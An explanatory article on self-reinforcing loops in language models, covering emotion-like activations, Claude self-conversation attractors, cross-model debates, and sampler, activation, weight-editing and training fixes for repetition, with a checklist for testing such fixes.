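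A model can copy a user's emotion from the latest message alone. Distress that rises under repeated criticism suggests that something accumulates, which could be either the model's apologies or the user's complaints. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports a similar pattern in real use, where persistent requests for harmful content seemed to turn standard refusals into expressions of distress. The requests and refusals also accumulated together in that case. Replacing the model's apologies with calm corrections while keeping every complaint would separate the effect of the apologies from that of the complaints. The difference between Claude generations shows that such a spiral isn't inevitable, but not which change in training removed it.

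Some of the evidence comes from tasks in which no user criticized the model. In one session, Mythos Preview had to answer a simple question with a command-line tool that returned no output, and it tried 847 times. Anthropic tracked directions in the model's activations that are similar to persona vectors but correspond to emotion concepts. The "frustrated" direction peaked early, while "desperate" rose gradually and then fluctuated. The model also wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate".

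A feedback loop could explain this, because each emotional comment became part of the model's input. The growing list of failures could also explain it, because any reader would infer from the list that the writer was desperate. Deleting the emotional comments and recomputing the activations would show how much the comments contributed.

Shorter episodes seem to switch on and off more than they build on themselves. In "answer thrashing", which is similar to the seahorse loop, a model intends to write one word and repeatedly writes another. Anthropic estimates that this happened in about 0.01% of the training transcripts. When it averaged the activity of emotion directions over 40 examples, directions such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose at the first wrong answer, stayed high while the model kept failing, and returned to normal once it recovered. If the angry text were sustaining itself,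 some of this activity would probably continue after the recovery.

### A user who only writes "hi"

Sending the same message every turn is an easy way to remove the user's influence. Anthropic sent Mythos Preview the word "hi" again and again. For about seven turns the replies were confused. Then the model settled on a way to fill its turns, often a serial story with a growing cast of animals, and escalated it over 50 to 100 turns. In one version, eleven animals from "Hi-topia" set out to confront the villain Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. The stories often built up to a climax at a round number of messages. Eventually the replies shrank to an emoji or two, or to "hi".

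The user never reacted to any of this, so the user's replies can't have driven the loop. The word "hi" doesn't mention Lord Bye-ron, so the story must have carried over from the model's earlier replies, either as text or through the cache. The messages did accumulate, however, and the model counted them, which gave it a reason to escalate towards the hundredth. Anthropic describes the general course of these conversations but doesn't say how many followed it.

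### Claude talking to Claude

The best-known persona shift occurred in conversations between two copies of Opus 4, with no human present. For the model's system card, Anthropic connected the copies and gave them only an open-ended prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". Nearly all the conversations soon turned to consciousness. The copies then thanked and praised each other at length, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations were about cosmic unity, with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

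In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The well-known spiral emoji was less typical, appearing in only 16.5% of the conversations. It averaged 15 uses per conversation across all 200, but 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total uses were in a single conversation.

The state could also appear when the model had a task. Anthropic ran automated tests in which another AI system gave Opus 4 particular roles, some of them harmful. In about 13% of these interactions, the model reached the same state within 50 turns. One conversation began with plans for a dark web network and ended with lines about a gateless gate. So the state doesn't depend entirely on an open-ended prompt or on talking to a cooperative copy of the same model.

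As in the paraphrase cycles, one copy can influence the other only through the text. But because the copies have the same weights, they can also reach the same subject independently. One opening message from Opus 4 contains a question about what kind of consciousness the other model has, before the other model has replied. The subject of consciousness therefore came up before any feedback, though the later move to gratitude and mantras could depend on it.

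Conversations between copies of later models ended differently. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic again ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between copies of each model. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The bliss ending occurred in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none for models from the 4.5 generation on. Opus 4.6 ended 57% of its conversations by exchanging single emojis, and Sonnet 4.6 ended 66% that way.

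Mythos Preview usually remained coherent when two copies of it talked to each other, but 55% of the conversations ended in circular discussion of why the copies could not stop. In one, a copy promised to let the next symbol be the last word. The other thanked it for the promise, and the first then had to take another turn. This feedback loop passes through the text, because a goodbye makes another goodbye likely. It also depends on software that requires a reply even when there is nothing left to write.

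### Debates between different models

If each model has its own attractor, two different models should pull each other in different directions. Ko and Geiping tested this in June 2026 with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, in which one side supported a proposal and the other opposed it. In some debates a model argued with a copy of itself, and in others seven models from six developers argued in pairs. They converted each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so the result reflected style and approach more than subject.

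Conversations between copies of the same model started in a similar region whichever model was used, then moved toward a different region for each model. The same happened when the copies had no side to defend, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions. These results are good signs of model-specific attractors.

Ko and Geiping also report a separation score, which is weaker evidence of separation than their plotted paths and repeated runs. The score is the average squared distance from a model's final replies to those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own replies. It ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and they treat values above 1 as a sign of separation. But two models with the same distribution of replies would score 2, because the average squared distance between two groups includes the spread within both. Four of the eight reported scores are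 below 2.

To measure the pull of a partner, Ko and Geiping used:

α = (m − a) · (b − a) / ‖b − a‖²

Here a is where a model ends up after talking with a copy of itself, b is where its partner ends up after talking with its own copy, and m is where the model ends up after talking with that partner. α is 0 if the model did not move towards the partner and 1 if it moved the full distance. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average α, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67. On average, two partners' final replies to each other were 24% closer together than their final replies in separate conversations with copies.

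Some movement would appear even without any influence from the partner, because a appears in both differences. If a is off to one side by chance in one run, the next run will tend to land closer to the average, which can look like the partner's influence. A better baseline would use two separate runs of each model with its copy. The replies also moved sideways by about 0.8 of the distance between the models, so imitation of the partner explains only part of the change.

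The models' behaviour suggests that they did influence their partners. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners began to do so more as well. GPT-4o mini and two other models made their partners more flattering. However, when copies of a model talked to each other without assigned sides, they settled at that model's own level of support for the proposals instead of becoming steadily more extreme. Feedback between copies can therefore keep a tendency stable without exaggerating it.

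### Why bliss, and why silence

The simplest explanation of the bliss conversations is that they amplify a slight bias. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Alexander (2025) compares them to asking ChatGPT to copy a picture, then copy the copy, hundreds of times. A barely visible tendency accumulates until the people in the picture are caricatures. According to Alexander, training Claude to be friendly, open-minded and curious produced a character who is "kind of a hippie". This has no visible effect in an answer about flatworm genetics, but it grows unchecked when two such characters talk to each other for long enough.

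A slight bias in each reply can have a large effect over a long conversation if most of the tone carries over from one reply to the next. Suppose each reply keeps a fraction k of the previous reply's spiritual tone and adds 0.05 of its own. The level then approaches 0.05 / (1 − k). If k is 0.5, the limit is 0.1, which nobody would notice. If k is 0.95, the limit is 1, twenty times the bias of a single reply, and the level gets 30% of the way there in 7 turns and 79% in 30. A user who keeps asking about code would make k small.

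Anthropic also ran conversations that the copies could end. The copies ended them after about seven turns on average, by which point they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but typically had not reached the spiritual phase.

In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview with *Asterisk* magazine, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, who both worked on the experiments at Anthropic, discuss this explanation. Bowman thinks it is about right, and that the models learned in fine-tuning to take conversations in a warm and curious direction. Fish accepts that talking to a copy could push some tendency to an extreme, but finds it surprising that it was nearly always this one. Amplification alone doesn't explain why Claude's many other tendencies rarely became extreme instead.

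A second explanation is that developers never fully defined the assistant character, as nostalgebraist argues in the 2025 essay "The Void", so the model has to fill the gap with patterns from human writing and from its training. A coding task determines most of what the assistant should write, but two assistants talking only to each other have little to guide them. This fits the drift that Lu and colleagues found in philosophical conversations, and their view that training ties models only loosely to the assistant persona. But an incompletely defined character could drift in any direction, whereas Opus 4 almost always ended up in the same place. Fish also points out that some of these characters are quite robust.

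Training could have supplied the missing direction by giving each model a personality. That would explain why Opus 4 talked about eternity and Mythos Preview about its own uncertainty, and why debating models ended up in different regions. Anthropic reports that it did not intentionally train Opus 4 to behave this way. Bowman adds that Claude models differ in their pretraining data and several parts of their fine-tuning at once, so comparing them can't identify the cause. A personality alone also doesn't explain the timing, since a model that liked spiritual language could use it from the first message. A trained bias that accumulates over the conversation explains both the direction and the delay, and seems the most likely explanation so far.

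Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objected that if each copy of the model exaggerates what the other has just written, the conversation should become more and more manic. Instead it winds down, and may end in many turns that are empty or contain only a candle emoji. Fish agreed that a straightforward extrapolation fails. Fish described the distinct phases the conversations pass through, from sober philosophy to speculation, then manic bliss, then calm emptiness, but did not explain why these changes happen.

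A loop can reinforce different things at different stages. Philosophical discussion may lead to agreement, then to gratitude, and then to the kind of phrases people use to end a conversation. A short reply is likely after a farewell, and an even shorter one is likely after several short replies, so the last stage would be a loop in which brevity reinforces itself. Bowman's description of Opus supports this order. The copies reach a natural stopping point on whatever subject they had, express gratitude for the discussion, and only then move into bliss.

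The behavior of later Claude models suggests that the silence is separate from the bliss ending. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 usually ended up replying with single emojis without any bliss ending, and Mythos Preview's replies to "hi" shrank in the same way after a long adventure story. In all of these conversations, the model had to keep replying after it had run out of things to write, and an empty message was the closest it could come to leaving.

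An experimenter could test whether short messages lead to more short messages by taking a bliss conversation that has dwindled to emojis and replacing the last ten messages with long ones from an earlier point in similar conversations. If the model copies then continue at length, the short messages were sustaining the pattern. If their messages shrink again within a turn or two, the cause lies further back in the conversation or in the model's training. Letting the copies end the conversation at that point would show whether they had been replying only because the software required it.

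## Ways to break a loop and what they cost

A loop through the text depends on the sampled token, the activations that the token produces, and the weights that turn those activations into the next token. Developers can intervene at any of these points, or retrain the model so that fewer loops start. Most of these methods also do other damage, and a model that stops repeating itself may still not finish its answer. A successful fix is weak evidence about the cause, because banning a word stops the model from repeating it no matter what caused the repetition.

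### Penalties on repeated tokens

Intervening in the sampler is easiest because it leaves the model unchanged. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared. A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each time the token has appeared.

A penalty that stops growing may be too weak to end a loop. Chen and Wang show that under top-p sampling with p at 0.9, a position locks when the loop token's probability reaches 90%, and a fixed penalty of 1, 2 or 3 raises that threshold only to 96.1%, 98.5% or 99.45%. Loop tokens often reach those probabilities. In ten of their eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of repeated passages locked. A frequency penalty that counted over the whole text left none locked. However, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, counts only the last 64 tokens by default, and with that limit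 56% to 99% of passages stayed locked in the same ten models.

Many programs also offer a multiplicative repetition penalty. If a token has already appeared, the penalty divides its logit by a number such as 1.3 when the logit is positive and multiplies it by that number when it is negative. The effect depends on where a model places zero, so the same setting affects different models differently. For example, a penalty of 1.3 lowers a logit of 4 by about 0.9. If every logit were 10 higher, the softmax probabilities would be the same, but the penalty would lower that token's logit by about 3.2. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, found that shifting all the logits changed 58% to 96% of greedily chosen tokens at a penalty of 1.3. On 200 specifications for JSON data, the penalty reduced the share of valid outputs from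 97% to 23%.

Lazaridis and colleagues found similar damage in code. They asked Gemma 4 E4B for a long Rust program 30 times. With a penalty of 1.30, 22 attempts ran to the token limit, and at least 20 of these contained broken code. The model wrote an invented command, `writable!`, after the penalty had made the real one, `writeln!`, less likely. The larger 31B model wrote clean code at the same setting, and a penalty of 1.15 did no visible damage to either model's code. They tested only one prompt, so 1.15 may still be harmful with others.

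### Penalties on repeated sequences

A more selective sampler, DRY, penalises a token only if it would continue a sequence that is already in the text. With llama.cpp's default settings, the amount it subtracts from the logit is:

0.8 × 1.75^(n − 2)

Here n is the number of tokens that match the earlier sequence so far. The penalty is zero when n is below 2, 0.8 when n is 2, and about 70 when n is 10.

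Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested DRY on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. DRY reduced the share of tokens that extended a repetition of an earlier sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. A control that changed logits equally often, but without looking for matches, reduced it only to 12.1%. DRY directly penalises the event that this measure counts, so the human ratings are more informative. When raters judged which output better avoided loops, they preferred DRY's in 48% of comparisons and the unmodified output in 7%.

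The two studies of DRY report different effects on mathematical performance. Weidmann and colleagues found no measurable loss on school mathematics problems with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 points in smaller models. Derivations have to repeat expressions, and DRY starts to penalise a repeat after only two matching tokens. Larger models may give the correct expression a high enough probability to write it despite the penalty, but neither study tested this.

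DRY also fails on some loops in structured text. It ignores matches that cross a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, to protect formatting. In JSON and short lists, one of these characters appears every few tokens, so n stays small however often the text repeats. In Chen and Wang's tests, 61% of locked passages stayed locked when the longest stretch without such a character was six tokens, which limits the penalty to 4.3. With a stretch of eight tokens, the limit rises to 13.1, and only 0.2% stayed locked.

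One remedy counts how many times the same token has followed the same 24 tokens and applies a penalty that triples with each further recurrence. In 1,800 structured answers from five models, 167 looped with DRY alone, and 150 of those ran to the token limit. With the count added, 34 looped and none reached the limit. Using the count instead of DRY's match length preserved accuracy in mathematics, with 92 loops, one of which reached the limit.

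These penalties suppress repetition that the user asked for as well as unwanted loops. On prompts for verbatim repetition, DRY reduced the completion rate from over 90% to about 10%, with or without the added count. Sampling at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens stopped Llama-3.1-8B from looping to the token limit on structured tasks, but the share of answers with at least 90% of the requested items fell from 52.8% to 23.1%.

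### Changes to activations and the cache

Changing activations can affect a topic or persona that no list of banned tokens would cover, as activation capping did for drifting conversations. But strong steering can itself cause repetition. When *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered two small models from English to Chinese, strong steering in the later layers increasingly made the text repetitive, even when it was in the intended language.

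Models use the parts that copy text, such as induction heads, to follow examples in a prompt, so switching them off can also remove that ability. In Llama-3.1-8B, Doan and colleagues found that removing three induction heads reduced the share of letter patterns the model recognised by about 76 percentage points. Switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers was a better compromise, since it reduced repetition with only a small loss of pattern recognition.

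*LoopGuard* breaks a loop by deleting the repeated passage from the attention cache. It monitors the last 256 tokens for a small vocabulary, text that compresses easily, and a long run of very confident predictions. It deletes the passage if at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists. It keeps the start of the prompt, a sparse sample of older text, and some recent text from outside the loop.

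On prompts designed to cause loops, two small models under greedy decoding looped in 93.5% to 100% of answers with the full cache and in 1.3% to 2.7% with this method. Constantly pruning the cache still left 79.8% of answers looping, so timing was important. The full method intervened nearly five times per answer on average, so one deletion was usually not enough.

This result fits the evidence that existing copies sustain a loop, but it doesn't separate the text channel from other information in the cache, because deleting a cache entry stops the model from reading both the word at that position and anything else stored there. The method is also not designed for loops that repeat an idea in new words. The early-warning monitor in *Circular Reasoning* can detect some of those, but it also raises many false alarms.

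### Editing Gemma 4's weights

Lazaridis and colleagues tried to fix looping in Gemma 4 permanently by changing a small part of each model. They used eight prompts that asked for lists, such as the episodes of *The Wire*. Each model answered every prompt eight times with thinking mode on and eight times with it off, giving 128 answers per model of up to 1,536 tokens each.

A tight loop is exact repetition of a short phrase. In a soft loop, the model continues a list but repeats the same entry, as E2B did when it wrote "Volans" 41 times. The detector reports a tight loop if the text ends with at least three exact copies of a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens. It reports a soft loop if at least four consecutive lines are identical apart from list markers, capitalization and spacing.

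To check the detector, human reviewers labelled 81 answers without seeing its results. The detector caught 36 of the 44 answers they considered repetitive and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 37, for a precision of 88% and a recall of 82%. The eight it missed contained long repeated blocks that exceeded 40 tokens or varied slightly from copy to copy.

The researchers then looked for neurons that supported a loop. They scored each neuron n in a chosen layer by:

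Δₙ = −Σₚ aₙ(p) × ∂ log P(t) / ∂aₙ(p)

Here aₙ(p) is the neuron's activation at position p, and P(t) is the probability of the repeated token. The score estimates how much log P(t) would change if the neuron were removed, so neurons with negative scores support the loop. For example, if the activation at one position is 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the score there is −0.6. By this estimate, removing the neuron at that position would multiply the token's probability by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55.

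The researchers used these scores only to find candidates, then tried many edits and kept those that reduced looping in complete answers with little effect on benchmark scores. In E2B, removing the three neurons in layer 10 that most supported the loop still left four loops, in which the model repeated other constellations. Reversing the sign of one neuron's output worked better, perhaps because it pushed the model away from the repeated entry instead of just removing a push towards it.

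The 26B model is a mixture of experts, so each layer sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. The researchers switched off three experts that the model had used for under 6% of tokens before a loop but for over 60% during it.

Tests of the final edits used six held-out prompts with new random seeds, giving 96 answers per model. Each model also received five random edits that matched the final edits in layers, number of components and type of change.

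| Model | Selected edit | Loops on original prompts (of 128) | Loops on held-out prompts (of 96) | Average held-out loops after random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | reverse one neuron in layer 10 and amplify one in layer 12 | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | remove three neurons in layer 18 | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | 14.6 |
| 26B | switch off three experts in layers 21 and 22 | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | 5.6 |
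| 31B | remove 1,062 neurons in layer 36 | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | 8.6 |

After the edits, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 held-out answers across the four models. All of these loops occurred on four prompts that reworded the originals. The other two prompts, which asked for the US states and the chemical elements, produced no loops before or after the edits, so the test is weak evidence about other tasks. An analysis that allowed for differences between prompts still found an overall reduction, but the result was not statistically clear for any single model.

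The random edits reduced the 46 loops to about 33 on average, so more than a third of the selected edit's improvement may come simply from disturbing the network. The selected edit did better than all five random ones in E4B, in 31B with thinking on, and in E2B with thinking off. In 26B, and in E2B with thinking on, some random edits did at least as well.

The E2B edit also made some answers less complete. The model ended 81 of its 96 held-out answers on its own, compared with 90 before the edit, and its average coverage of the requested lists fell from 79.5% to 69.5%.

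### Two warnings about causal claims

In E2B, the layers that write a repeated token differed greatly from those where an edit prevents the loop. In one loop over constellations, the model gave "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", a probability of 99.997%. This fell to 1.7% when the MLP output in layer 13 was removed, to almost zero when the attention output in layer 14 was removed, and to 0.2% when the MLP output in layer 15 was removed. Removing loop-supporting neurons in layer 15 was still worse than no edit, because the model committed to a different constellation. This happened even though the drops in probability seem to be strong evidence that layers 13 to 15 cause the loop.

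By contrast, removing the layer 10 neuron at the same position changed the probability by less than 0.01 percentage points. Lazaridis and colleagues think its effect accumulates over hundreds of tokens. A loop through the text could cause this, if a small bias at each step changes what the model reads next. The effect could also build up through the cache, which the edit changes at every position, and they did not separate the two routes. Their result shows that measuring an ablation's effect on one next-token prediction can miss a component that helps determine whether a complete answer loops.

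A second reason for caution is that the neuron rankings are unstable. Even between loops on the same prompt, the average rank correlation was only 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A list of "repetition neurons" from a single rollout may therefore describe little beyond that rollout. The E4B edit still did better than every random edit, so an unstable ranking can lead to a useful fix without identifying a general mechanism.

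### Training against loops

Training can make loops less likely to start. Unlikelihood training, which Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) when the model gives probability p to an earlier token that would be a wrong continuation. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 99%. In their survey of excessive generation, Zhang and colleagues cite an argument that such penalties may not fully correct the model's skewed probabilities. Training models to rely less on copying addresses an earlier cause of loops, but the HAPAX models, which were trained this way, lost much of their ability to continue a repeated sequence when they should. OpenAI found with the goblins that changing a reward can also come too late.

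Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes a newer approach that trains the model only at the point where a loop begins. The developers generate answers to prompts that often cause loops and find the first token of the first repeat. They select up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions at that position. Training then makes these alternatives more likely than the original token, while an extra penalty keeps the other logits close to their previous values. The model becomes less likely to enter a loop, unlike with a growing repetition penalty, which makes a loop easier to leave.

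The method reduced looping from 10.2% to 1.4% of answers to difficult prompts on an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model. On Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding, looping fell from 22.9% to 1%. Liquid AI warns that training for too long can damage the model and create new loops. Even a successful round can leave other tokens that start loops, so the company sometimes repeats the process.

Lazaridis and colleagues compared this method with editing 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B, using 400 prompts not used in either fix. According to Liquid AI's detector, the original model looped on 181 prompts, the edited model on 104, and the trained model on none. The edit ended 111 loops but caused 34 new ones. When the researchers continued training for the full pass through the data, 26 answers looped and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 88% to 15%.

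Preference training also needs enough examples of loops. For Gemma 4 E4B, the procedure produced only about 2,000 training pairs, compared with 20,000 for Qwen. After training, 18 of Gemma's 96 held-out answers looped, the same number as before.

In the best Qwen result, preference training left no loops, but 113 of the 181 answers that had originally looped still failed to finish before the token limit. Across all 400 prompts, the original model ended 95 answers on its own, the edited model 166 and the trained model 189.

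### Endless self-correction

A model that keeps revising the same uncertain fact can run to the token limit without repeating itself exactly. Lazaridis and colleagues call this doom looping, though Liquid AI uses the term for verbatim repetition. In one case, the 31B model kept returning to the title of an episode of *The Wire*. It proposed "The Detail", rejected it, wrote that it was looping, and started again.

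The problem became clear at higher token limits of 4,000 or 8,000. The table gives results for 48 answers per version, from the three prompts most likely to cause problems, with thinking on and no repetition penalty.

| Model | Tight or soft loop | Endless self-correction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

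In both the 26B and 31B models, the edit reduced detected loops but also the number of finished answers. Adding a repetition penalty of 1.15 to the edited models raised that number to 32 for 26B and at least 20 for 31B. The smaller E2B and E4B models still finished nearly all their answers.

The likely explanation is that the larger models lacked the fact they needed, and preventing repetition could not supply it. The researchers did not test this directly, for example by putting the correct list of episodes in the prompt to see whether the self-correction stops. In the 26B model, they switched off experts that were active during self-correction, but the model then looped in five of eight attempts to list the original Pokémon. These experts may also be involved in ordinary checking.

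Better instructions can sometimes end this kind of loop. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) describes an AI system that kept proposing new approaches to a mathematical problem and meeting the same obstacle in different notation, sometimes for hours. Two instructions reliably stopped these loops: the system had to state what would prove each approach wrong and check each new idea against a written record of what it had already ruled out. The paper reports no controlled comparison, but the record is an example of generated text that helps a model leave a loop.

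### A checklist for testing a fix

1. Use prompts that played no part in choosing the fix. Reversing one neuron in E2B ended all 13 loops on the original prompts, but on held-out prompts it ended five and started three.
2. Generate whole rollouts, with a token limit high enough to reveal slow failures such as endless self-correction.
3. Compare the fix with random edits of the same size and type in the same layers. Use more than five if possible, because an edit that is no better than random still has a one-in-six chance of beating all five.
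4. Check whether answers are finished, complete and correct, as well as free of loops. Include tasks that require repetition, such as copying a passage or writing code.
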